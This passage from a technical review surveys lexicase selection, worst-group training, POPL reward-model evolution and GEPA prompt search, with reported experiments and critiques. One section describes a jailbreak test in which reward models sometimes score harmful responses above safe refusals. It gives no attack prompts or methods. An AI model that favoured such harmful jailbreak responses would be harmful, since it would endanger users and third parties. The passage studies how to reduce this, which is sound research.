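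Sobania (2021), in *On the Generalizability of Programs Synthesized by Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming*, compared lexicase selection with tournaments and with proportionate selection, in which a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its aggregated score. The study used a system that builds programs with a formal grammar, and evolved populations of 3,000 programs for 100 generations on seven PSB1 exercises. Lexicase selection overfitted especially on exercises with few possible outputs, such as true or false. On one such exercise, its programs also had more lines of code and more control structures, such as if-statements, than those from the other methods.

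Lexicase selection may encourage this kind of complexity. If a program gains an if-statement that happens to give the right answer on one difficult training case, selection favours the program whenever that case comes up early, even if the if-statement doesn't reflect the real rule. Such lucky additions are common when there are only two possible answers.

Sobania improved results on unseen tests by continuing the search after one program had passed every training case, collecting more such programs and choosing the smallest. The extra criterion is necessary because these programs have identical scores, so lexicase selection can only choose between them at random. Size can't break the tie between copies of one language model, which all have the same number of weights, so a developer would need another criterion, such as results on a separate set of tests.

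Down-sampling changes the tests in every generation, but its success doesn't seem to come from making candidates more adaptable. Boldi, Helmuth and Spector (2022), in *The Environmental Discontinuity Hypothesis for Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, compared abrupt and gradual changes on the Fuel Cost exercise, with 50 runs for each method. With samples of ten cases, replacing the whole sample every generation gave 39 successes, and replacing one case at a time gave 40 or 41, depending on how the method chose which case to drop. Lexicase selection on all 200 cases gave 17. Samples that shared no cases with recent ones also did about as well as ordinary random samples.

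Boldi and colleagues suggest that many cases overlap in what they test, so even a completely new sample tests much the same behaviour. They also cite evidence that down-sampling works because it lets the search examine more programs.

### Robots and walls of different heights

Experiments with simulated robots come closer to testing changed conditions. Moore and Stanton (2017), in *Lexicase Selection Outperforms Previous Strategies for Incremental Evolution of Virtual Creature Controllers*, evolved neural networks that control a four-legged robot. The robot has 20 seconds to climb over a wall and reach a target on the other side, and its score depends on how close it gets. Each of 100 wall heights is a test case. The robot cannot sense the wall's height, so it needs a way of walking that works for all 100 heights.

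Each population had 50 robots. To save computation, lexicase selection tested them on five random wall heights per generation, and robots within 5% of the best score counted as tied. The other strategies used one height per generation but ran for five times as many generations, so every method used 250,000 simulations. Lexicase selection did significantly better than always using the highest wall or using a random height in each generation. It did not differ significantly from three strategies designed for this task that repeatedly raised and lowered the wall.

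The best robots from these lexicase runs crossed 70 of the 100 heights on average. With ten heights per generation, a wider margin for ties and 5,000 generations, the average rose to 85, significantly better than the specially designed strategies. But this version used ten times as many simulations, so selection may not fully explain the result.

The follow-up, *Tiebreaks and Diversity*, compared lexicase selection directly with averaging. The averaging method tested every robot on all 100 heights and ran tournaments on the mean score. The best version of lexicase selection used only five heights per generation and did significantly better over 20 runs. However, the earlier comparisons on evolved programs found that tournaments also improve when they average over a small, changing sample. The robot study had no tournaments on the mean of five random heights, so its results can't separate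 the benefit of lexicase selection from that of changing the sample.

Robots in these experiments could encounter every height during evolution. In *The Limits of Lexicase Selection in an Evolutionary Robotics Task*, Moore and Stanton (2019) restricted the heights. In each generation they drew ten heights from a window covering 10% to 100% of the range, and they moved the window at intervals of 1 to 5,000 generations. With the narrowest window and the longest interval, a population encountered only about ten neighbouring heights throughout its evolution.

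A window covering 75% of the range did about as well as the full range, while windows of 25% or 10% did significantly worse. Even the weakest settings produced robots that crossed about 60 heights on average, though low walls were easy under every setting. Diversity did not predict which populations would generalise, contrary to what Moore and Stanton had suggested a year earlier. Populations with narrow windows were more diverse.

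In *Objective Sampling Strategies for Generalized Locomotion Behavior with Lexicase Selection*, Moore and Stanton (2021) later added a new task, in which they removed the wall and placed the target anywhere on a half-circle around the robot. Robots that had evolved only on the wall task could often reach targets almost straight ahead but did much worse with targets to the side. Robots that had evolved on both tasks learned to turn almost perfectly within 500 generations.

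Stanton and Moore (2022), in *Lexicase Selection for Multi-task Evolutionary Robotics*, added a task in which the robot has to keep a box balanced on its back for 20 seconds. Robots that had evolved only on walls couldn't do this and dropped the box after about three seconds. Robots that evolved on both tasks carried the box nearly perfectly but crossed only low walls, probably because carrying calls for small, steady leg movements and climbing calls for large ones. When training switched between the two tasks every 50 generations, the final robots couldn't cross any walls. Lexicase selection protects a skill only while the sample includes cases that test it.

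The experiments with restricted heights and new tasks used only lexicase selection, so they show how far the robots' skills transferred but not whether selection by average would have done worse. No published experiment appears to have evolved candidates on one mix of cases, tested them on another and compared lexicase selection with an averaged score. Lexicase selection should in principle help when the mix changes, because it keeps candidates that do well on rare cases, but developers can't yet cite a measured benefit.

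### Minimising the loss of the worst group

*Worst-group training* does have direct evidence on changed mixes. The developer divides the training examples into groups and looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max\,\{\,L_1(\theta),\; L_2(\theta),\; \dots,\; L_m(\theta)\,\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $m$ is the number of groups, and $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on the examples in group $g$. The average loss under any mix of the groups can't exceed the loss of the worst group, so a low maximum guarantees a low average loss for every mix. This guarantee doesn't extend to situations outside the groups.

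The classic experiments are from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who called the method *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO. They used three datasets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

- *Waterbirds.* The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and waterbirds usually appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
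- *CelebA.* The network has to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- *MultiNLI.* The network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs contain such a word when the second sentence follows from the first.

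A network that relies on the clue has high average accuracy but does badly on the rare group. Worst-group training made little difference at first. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and worst-group training had little left to correct. The networks did badly on the rare groups only when tested on new examples.

The method worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by ending training early. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

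| Dataset | Average loss, full training | Group DRO, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Early stopping without group DRO worsened performance on the worst group in the two image datasets, because a network that can't fit all the training data first loses accuracy on the rare group. Both early stopping and group DRO were therefore needed. A strong penalty on large weights worked about as well as early stopping on the image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI. Early stopping and weight penalties both prevent a perfect fit and are forms of *regularisation*.

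Group DRO with early stopping had moderately lower average accuracy than full training on the average loss. The difference was 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI.

A model may still generalise less well on small groups than on large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong weight penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant the developer chooses. This adds ten times as much to the loss of a group of 100 examples as to that of a group of 10,000, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

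Lexicase selection also can't distinguish between models that all fit the training cases perfectly. Datasets like Waterbirds would be a good test of lexicase selection on image classifiers, since existing experiments on them measured only average accuracy.

### Worst-group training on human preferences

The groups can also be groups of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, analysed what happens when one reward model learns from raters with different preferences. The best fit is a weighted average of the groups' preferences, with each group's share of the comparisons as its weight. They proved a lower bound on the distance between the resulting reward parameters $\phi^*$ and the parameters $\phi_u^*$ that would suit group $u$:

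$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

The group's share of the comparisons is $\eta(u)$, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features the reward model uses. If two groups have equally distinctive preferences, the bound for one that supplies 10% of the comparisons is nine times the bound for one that supplies 90%. They derived a similar bound for the language model trained on that reward.

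In a small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, the majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but did not learn the preference for short ones.

Their alternative learns a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group and trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise the reward of the worst-off group:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

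The method doesn't need group labels. The expectation-maximization algorithm infers the groups by alternately estimating which raters belong together and refitting the reward models. In the earlier example of ten raters, it might reveal that doctors judge medical answers differently, if the data included enough of their comparisons.

Finding the worst-off group requires a common scale for the rewards, which lexicase selection does not need. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between responses, so adding 5 to all its rewards would fit the data equally well but could change which group has the lowest reward.

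*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-group idea to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as the standard framework for fairness between groups with different preferences, but questions whether it stays fair when the minority is very small. A separate reward model for such a group has few comparisons to learn from. The paper proposes a representation shared by all groups, so that a small group can benefit from what the model learns from the others.

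Research from 2026 addresses missing group labels and a worst group that keeps changing. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adapts the approach to GRPO and can group prompts by their current difficulty instead of by fixed labels. The developer then doesn't have to name the groups beforehand, but a rare safety prompt may share a group with many hard mathematics problems, and the group's average can hide the result on that prompt.

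*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) deals with training data from several sources. The source on which the model does worst changes during training, so an algorithm has to keep track of it instead of concentrating on one source throughout. Rare sources are hard to track because the algorithm works from small batches, which seldom include any of their examples.

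Worst-group objectives are still far from routine in preference learning. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging systematically disadvantages minority groups and that developers should correct this during reward learning, not after deployment. It leaves tests on companies' real preference data to future work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling everyone's judgements is already an implicit rule for whose preferences count. Methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make the rule explicit, although the survey considers some of their links to the theory of collective choice unsettled.

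### One balanced model or a varied set

Neither worst-group training nor lexicase selection relies on the plain average, but they favour different candidates. In the earlier table of five candidates, p1, p2 and p4 tie for the lowest mean error, 1.75, and for the lowest worst-case error, since none of them has an error above 3 on any case. Lexicase selection picks the other two, p3 and p5, 58% of the time, although their worst errors are 6 and 5.

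Worst-group training is meant to produce one balanced model that is safe to release even when nobody knows which cases will be common. p1, p2 and p4 each have an average error of at most 3 under every mix of the four cases. Releasing a single model picked by lexicase selection would be riskier, because more than half the time it would be a specialist with a serious weakness.

Lexicase selection keeps a varied set of candidates for the search to build on. For each case, the set includes a candidate with the lowest error, which is 0 on c1 and c2, 2 on c3 and 1 on c4. A developer who kept this set, instead of only p4, could switch to p5 if most users turned out to need c4. If the developer could also recognise each kind of request as it arrived, they could send it to the best candidate, and no error would exceed 2.

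The methods also need different information. Group DRO in its original form requires a group label for every training example, but not for new examples once the model is in use. Lexicase selection needs no group labels. Good labels are valuable, though. In the example with a thousand cases, a developer who made the ten safety cases a group would always choose A, which passes all of them, while lexicase selection chooses A only 25% of the time.

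Poor group labels can remove the benefit. Suppose the developer grouped the thousand cases by language instead, with 99 ordinary cases and one safety case in each of ten languages. If the passes were spread evenly, A would pass 91 cases in every language and B would pass 93, so worst-group selection would choose B. Making each case its own group wouldn't help either. Both models fail 60 of the ordinary cases, so both would get the worst possible score.

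Worst-group training is less sensitive than lexicase selection to isolated wrong labels. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 examples, so one wrong label changes the group's accuracy by less than two percentage points. But if many labels in a group are wrong, the group's loss may stay high whatever the model learns, and worst-group training will keep concentrating on that group at the expense of the others. Lexicase selection, by contrast, skips a case that every candidate fails.

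A developer could use lexicase selection to choose parents and worst-group accuracy to choose the model for release. The search could then build on specialists, but only a model that did well on every group would reach users. Only the final tests would need group labels, but they would have to include enough examples of each rare group to measure its accuracy reliably.

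## Reward models selected on single human comparisons

A developer can vary a reward model with little compute by changing only its last layer, so keeping hundreds of versions is practical. In *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) used this to apply lexicase selection directly to alignment data. Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), treats each human comparison as a test case and evolves a set of reward models. They tested it on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The set scored the harmful response higher in 17.6% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for a single reward model trained in the usual way on the same comparisons.

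### Raters who differ in ways the data don't record

*Hidden context* is anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or how they understood the instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) introduced the idea with the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need it.

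A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not by how much. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so a reward model trained on them will score the answer without it higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training on such data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes a reward model that can give each answer any score and unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers. An answer that wins a majority against every rival can therefore get a lower reward than one of them. In their example, answer a beats b in 60% of comparisons and c in 60%, while b beats c in 90%. Against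 the other two answers, a wins 60% on average and b wins 65%, so b gets the higher reward.

They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. If half the raters gain three units from an answer and half lose one, the comparisons split evenly, as they would if half gained one and half lost three. Lexicase selection has the same limit because it uses the same comparisons. A set of reward models selected this way can show that raters disagree, but not how much each side gains or loses.

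### A range of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, *distributional preference learning*, trains one reward model to give each response a range of possible scores. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

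where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version instead gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both versions, a wide range is a sign that raters judged similar responses by different standards.

The developer can then rank responses by a low quantile of the range instead of the mean. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because some raters found it helpful and others found it dangerous, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks higher by 1st percentile, at about −0.7 compared with −3.7.

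A developer can also use the ranges to detect hidden context in a dataset. With the simpler version, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the responses themselves explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for comparisons based on helpfulness and 0.77 for those based on harmlessness, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a co-author describes this kind of detection as the method's main use.

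Boldi and colleagues object that keeping a separate range for each state discards which opinions belong to the same people. For example, suppose half the raters value states A and B at 1 and state C at 0, and the other half value A and B at 0 and C at 1. Each state has the same range, an even chance of 0 or 1. But a plan that visits A and B gives half the raters 2 points and the other half nothing, while a plan that visits B and C gives everyone 1 point. The ranges alone can't distinguish these plans, but a set of reward models can, because each model scores all three states from one point of view.

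This advantage applies to tasks with several steps. Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that it disappears when a reward model scores one complete response at a time, which is usual for chatbots and is how their own language-model experiment worked.

### One comparison at a time

In POPL, a reward model passes a comparison if it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. The method picks parents with the basic lexicase procedure, `select_parent`, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. It needs no information about how many groups of raters there are or who belongs to which:

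```
evolve_reward_models(comparisons):
    population = reward models with random differences
    for each generation:
        parents = empty list
        repeat once for each place in the population:
            add select_parent(population, comparisons) to parents
        population = parents, each with random noise added
    return population
```

The same procedure can evolve policies without a reward model. A policy passes a comparison if it assigns a higher probability to the sequence of actions the rater preferred than to the alternative.

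If every model left in the pool fails a comparison, the pool stays the same. So when two groups of raters contradict each other, and a comparison from the first group has removed every model that fits the second group's view, a later comparison from the second group can't remove the models that remain.

In the earlier example, only the doctor among the ten raters preferred the safer answer. A reward model that fits the doctor's judgement is selected whenever the doctor's comparison comes first, which is one pick in ten. More generally, suppose each of two groups has a model that fits it perfectly. Each model's share of the picks then equals its group's share of the comparisons on which the groups conflict, however many copies of each model there are. A population of 1,000 models would therefore probably keep one for a group that supplied only 1% of those comparisons.

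Raters also make mistakes, so Boldi and colleagues use a probabilistic version of the test. A candidate reward model passes a comparison with the probability it assigns to the rater's choice. Under the usual logistic formula, a model that scores the chosen response two units higher than the rejected one passes 88% of the time, and a model that scores it two units lower passes 12% of the time. One mistaken comparison therefore doesn't always eliminate a good model, but a good model can also fail a correct comparison.

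### A theorem for labels without noise

Boldi and colleagues prove that if the labels contain no noise, the best policy for each group of raters is Pareto-optimal on the full set of comparisons. A search for Pareto-optimal policies therefore wouldn't rule out any group's best policy.

The paper's written definition of Pareto-optimality is stricter than the usual one, because it requires a policy to pass at least one comparison that *no* other policy passes. Suppose policy P passes comparisons 1 and 2, Q passes 2 and 3, and R passes 1 and 3. None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal in the usual sense, but none meets the stricter definition. The theorem covers all possible policies, and none of them could meet the stricter definition, because for any policy that passes a comparison, a very slightly different policy passes it too. The proof relies on ordinary dominance, so the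 theorem makes sense only with the usual definition.

Even with noiseless labels, the argument can fail. Suppose teachers prefer answer A to B and answer C to D, while students prefer D to C. The dataset contains one comparison from a teacher, who chose A over B, and one from a student, who chose D over C. A policy that ranks A above B and D above C passes both comparisons, so it dominates the policy teachers want, which passes only the first. The theorem fails here because no teacher labelled the pair on which the groups disagree. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so this gap is likely to be common.

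Boldi and colleagues partly address this by requiring enough regularisation. If a model can't easily combine a teacher's view on one pair with a student's view on another, the two comparisons conflict in practice. How well POPL separates groups therefore depends on the regularisation the developer chooses.

Lexicase selection also finds only candidates that are Pareto-optimal within the current population, and better ones may exist outside it. Boldi and colleagues expect a large population to approach the best possible set over many generations, but they leave the conditions under which this happens to future work.

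### Two groups in a toy problem and a maze

Their simplest experiment uses options numbered from 0 to 1. All raters value an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the raters value options at 0.8 or above at twice their number, and the other half value them at zero. Option 0.9 is therefore close to the best for half the raters and among the worst for the rest. Its Borda count is 0.5, the same as that of option 0.4, so a single standard reward model would score the two equally, even though neither half of the raters values them equally.

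POPL evolved 100 reward functions for 100 generations. Boldi and colleagues compared it with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx), which draws many reward functions at random and favours those that best fit all the comparisons as a whole. They then chose one function for each group using a few of that group's comparisons, 2% of the size of the training set. POPL's set contained a suitable function for each group. B-REx's set was concentrated on the group that liked the high options, and the function chosen for the other group did not rank the high options below the rest.

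The second experiment used Minigrid, a simple simulated world in which an agent moves between squares. The agent had to reach a goal through either a top door or a bottom door, and each of two simulated groups preferred a different door. POPL evolved policies directly and produced suitable ones for each group. When 500 policies were instead fine-tuned by gradient descent on the same kind of comparisons, one group had no suitable policy among them. The two methods took about the same time to run. Both experiments used simulated raters and reported results as plots of the chosen reward functions and the agent's routes, without success rates over repeated runs.

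### The jailbreak test

The language-model experiment used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Half of its comparisons record which of two responses is more helpful, and half record which is less harmful. For a single reward model trained on all of them, the standard that the rater applied is hidden context.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prepared this data for their own study. With the original labels, reward models could infer the standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard, so the conflict in the data is partly artificial.

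Boldi and colleagues started from a Llama-2-7B reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained on the dataset. They changed only the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a response into a score. They used POPL to evolve 1,000 versions of this layer for 100 generations, then drew 100 at random from the last generation. This took less than an hour on one A100 graphics processor.

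The test set had 187 pairs, each with one safe and one harmful response to a jailbreak prompt, written by ChatGPT or Claude. The *jailbreak rate* is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. *Helpfulness accuracy* is the share of ordinary test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response raters found more helpful, so random guessing would score 50%.

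| Method | Comparisons used | Score used for ranking | Jailbreak rate (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | Single score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distributional, mean and variance | Both | Mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Distributional, mean and variance | Both | 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
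| Distributional, categorical | Both | Mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distributional, categorical | Both | 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |
| B-REx | Both | Mean | 28.3 | 67.5 |
| B-REx | Both | 10th percentile | 27.8 | 50.4 |
| POPL | Both | Mean | 17.6 | 66.1 |
| POPL | Both | 10th percentile | 15.0 | 65.7 |

Using the mean score, POPL lowered the jailbreak rate by 7.5 points and helpfulness accuracy by 2.1 points compared with standard training on the same data. Standard training on harmlessness alone lowered the jailbreak rate much further, but the resulting reward model was useless for judging helpfulness. POPL's reduction in jailbreak rate was about a third of the difference between the two standard models, and its loss in helpfulness accuracy was about a ninth of the difference.

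The test had only 187 pairs, so error rates of 25.1% and 17.6% correspond to 47 and 33 errors. If the two results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. Both models were tested on the same pairs, so the evidence may be stronger than that, but calculating how much stronger would require the result for each pair. POPL also depends on random noise, and the table gives only one figure per method, with no measure of variation between runs.

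Categorical distributional learning had the lowest jailbreak rate of any method trained on both kinds of comparison, at 13.4%. It beat POPL by only three pairs, and its figure comes from ranking by the 1st percentile, while POPL's comes from ranking by the 10th. The 1st percentile is more cautious, so POPL might have matched or beaten 13.4% at that setting, perhaps with lower helpfulness.

Like POPL, B-REx produces a set of last layers, but it chooses them by their overall fit. Its jailbreak rate was higher than that of standard training, so having a set of reward models is evidently not enough to reduce jailbreaks. However, the two methods also search differently, and Boldi and colleagues did not run POPL with tournament selection on the share of comparisons that each model ranks correctly. That control would show how much of the improvement comes from selecting on individual comparisons.

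All these figures describe how reward models rank responses that already exist. Nobody trained a chatbot on POPL's rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a chatbot would produce fewer harmful answers. Training would also push it towards responses that score unusually well, and these may be unlike any in the test.

### Averaging again when the set is used

Standard reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so the developer has to combine the 100 scores from POPL's set of reward models. Boldi and colleagues used the mean or the 10th percentile, and either can hide a view that selection preserved. Suppose some models in the set reflect harmlessness and the rest reflect helpfulness. The harmlessness models score a harmful answer at −5 and a refusal at 1, while the helpfulness models score the same responses at 2 and 0, respectively.

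| Harmlessness models (of 100) | Mean: harmful answer | Mean: refusal | 10th percentile: harmful answer | 10th percentile: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 0.05 | 2 | 0 |

With 40 harmlessness models, both methods rank the refusal above the harmful answer, but with 20, only the percentile does. With five, both rank the harmful answer higher, the percentile because the tenth-lowest score now comes from a helpfulness model. A low percentile protects a view only if enough models in the set score responses according to it, and under lexicase selection that share depends on how many comparisons support the view. The developer could instead rank by the lowest score, much as MaxMin-RLHF does with groups of raters, but then one badly evolved model could rule out any response by giving it a very low score.

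The experiments don't test this weakness. In both the toy problem and the language-model data, the two conflicting views were about equally common, so neither was rare.

Combining the scores also makes a common scale necessary again. Doubling all of a reward model's scores doesn't change how it ranks any pair, but it doubles the model's influence on the mean. Boldi and colleagues subtracted each model's median score on the training data, which corrects for models that score everything too high or too low, but not for models whose scores are more spread out.

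The mean may still be better than standard training, for a reason related to the Pell Grant example. Standard training counts how often an answer wins, while a mean over separate models also takes into account the size of the differences in score, so a few very low scores for a dangerous answer can outweigh many slightly positive ones. This could explain why POPL's mean did well on the jailbreak test, although Boldi and colleagues did not examine this explanation.

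A developer can avoid combining the scores by giving each group of users its own reward model. The toy problem and the maze used this approach, which requires a few comparisons from every group. If the dataset records which rater made each comparison, other methods can personalise rewards more directly. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one that learns a short numerical profile for each user and another that learns to adapt from little feedback. When the hidden context is the labelling standard, the developer can supply it to the reward model. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) did this with the same relabelled data by training reward models that take the objective as an input.

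But personal reward models handle safety problems poorly. A user who wants help with a poison would get a reward model that suits them, even though the poison would harm someone else.

### Wrong labels count as cases

POPL gives an accidental mistake the same chance of coming first as a comparison from a thoughtful minority. The theorem assumes noiseless labels, but the labels in the language-model experiment were very noisy. When GPT-3.5 judged pairs by the same standard as the original human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which Siththaranjan and colleagues describe as similar to the agreement between researchers and raters in earlier work. If GPT-3.5 and the raters had been equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would have been wrong on about a quarter of the pairs.

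Random mistakes do less damage than this suggests, because they have no consistent pattern. A reward model that fits one mistaken label gains no advantage on the next, while a model that fits a real group's view tends to pass all of that group's comparisons. But selection may end too soon for this to matter. If each comparison removed 30% of the pool, 1,000 models would shrink to one after about 20 comparisons, about five of which would have wrong labels.

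Consistent mistakes are a bigger problem. If raters regularly prefer confident answers to accurate ones, POPL will keep reward models that share this preference, just as it would keep models that reflect a group's legitimate concern. It will also preserve the views of raters who are prejudiced or want the chatbot to cause harm. Boldi and colleagues warn that catering to specific groups could reinforce existing biases, and they recommend auditing the data and the resulting systems.

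### A last layer evolved without gradients

POPL improves its candidates only by adding random noise and selecting again. Boldi and colleagues call this lack of gradients a major limitation. Random search can work on the last layer of Llama-2-7B because that layer has only 4,096 inputs, but it is much harder with all seven billion weights. Qiu and colleagues trained whole models without gradients, but they scored each version of the model by a single total reward.

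Changing only the last layer also limits what POPL can recover. The rest of the network comes from standard training on the combined comparisons, so lexicase selection can recover a rare view only if that training left enough information about it in the network. If the network never learned to detect something that matters to a small group, such as whether an answer mentions a drug interaction, the last layer cannot give it weight.

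### Later work

The POPL paper appeared at a reinforcement learning conference in 2025. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of its language-model result, or any other work that uses lexicase selection to train a language model's reward model or policy.

Later work by the same lead author keeps rewards separate while still using gradients. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the advantage calculation in GRPO so that one language model learns to write a set of solutions, each suited to a different trade-off between several rewards. On four tasks, this matched or beat the strongest single-reward methods when a search procedure could try several solutions and keep the best, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. The specialists are one model's outputs instead of a population of models, so the method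 avoids training many copies.

Other recent projects do evolve populations of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a language model, but they select on aggregated scores. *PopuLoRA* (2026) trains four "teacher" adapters that set problems and four "student" adapters that solve them, and ranks the adapters within each group by a rating based on all their matches. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes EvoPref, which evolved 32 adapters for 200 generations on 52,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. EvoPref selected for high average reward and varied behaviour, and ended with 28 adapters that no other adapter dominated on those two measures.

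A developer could replace EvoPref's average with lexicase selection on the individual comparisons, but 32 adapters would be too few to protect a small group's view reliably. If a group supplied 10% of the conflicting comparisons and one adapter fitted its view, that adapter would have about a 3.4% chance of not being selected in each generation, and it would almost certainly disappear within 200 generations. Evolving prompts takes less computation than evolving adapters. The closest recent use of lexicase selection with language models, *SEPO* (2026), selects prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

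## Evolved prompts that keep the best candidate for each task

SEPO is unusual in using lexicase selection on prompts. Most recent prompt searches that keep a separate score for each test case build on a related method, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced. A candidate in GEPA is a set of written instructions for a model whose weights stay fixed, so dozens of candidates take up almost no storage. GEPA chooses which prompt to improve next based on which prompts do best on individual tasks. On four benchmarks, this raised scores about twice as much as always improving the prompt with the best average did. But GEPA still uses averages to choose which new prompts to keep and which one to return at the end.

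### Rewriting a prompt by reflection

Most evolutionary methods change candidates at random. GEPA instead asks a language model to read a record of what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. The developer supplies a starting prompt, a training set, a validation set and a scoring function, which can also return written feedback such as a compiler error. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool as the parent.
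2. Run it on a small batch of training tasks (three in the experiments), and record the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any feedback.
3. Show this record to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
5. If it passes, add it to the pool and score it on every validation task.

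When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. If the system makes several model calls with different prompts, GEPA rewrites one prompt per round.

### Choosing the parent

GEPA uses per-task scores in the first step, when it chooses a parent from the table of validation scores. For each task, it finds the best score so far and lists every prompt that achieved it. It then removes any prompt that another listed prompt dominates. Finally, it draws one of the remaining prompts at random, with probability proportional to the number of lists the prompt is on.

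Applied to the earlier table of five candidates and four cases, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Candidate | Best on | GEPA | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | c1, c3 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| p2 | c1, c3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p3 | c1, c2 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| p4 | c1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| p5 | c4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

None of the five dominates another, so all of them remain. The specialist p5 gets half the share it has under lexicase selection, and the all-rounder p4, which lexicase selection never picks, gets as much as p5.

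These differences come entirely from ties. If no two candidates ever tied, both methods would pick each candidate in proportion to the number of cases on which it is best. When candidates tie, lexicase selection uses further cases to separate them, while GEPA gives each one full credit. For example, four candidates tie on c1, so that case adds four entries to GEPA's lists, while c4 adds only one.

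Ties are common on pass-or-fail tasks because every prompt that passes a task shares the best score on it. If no prompt passes, they all tie. The number of tasks on which a prompt has the best score is therefore the number it passes plus the number that no prompt passes. The second number is the same for every prompt, so among prompts that no other prompt dominates, GEPA favours those with higher averages, but only in proportion to their counts of best scores.

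This makes it easier for similar prompts to crowd out a specialist. In the earlier example with a thousand cases, suppose the pool holds A and 19 variants of B, where each variant fails a different ordinary case that all the other candidates pass. GEPA would pick A about 5% of the time, while lexicase selection would still pick it about 25% of the time.

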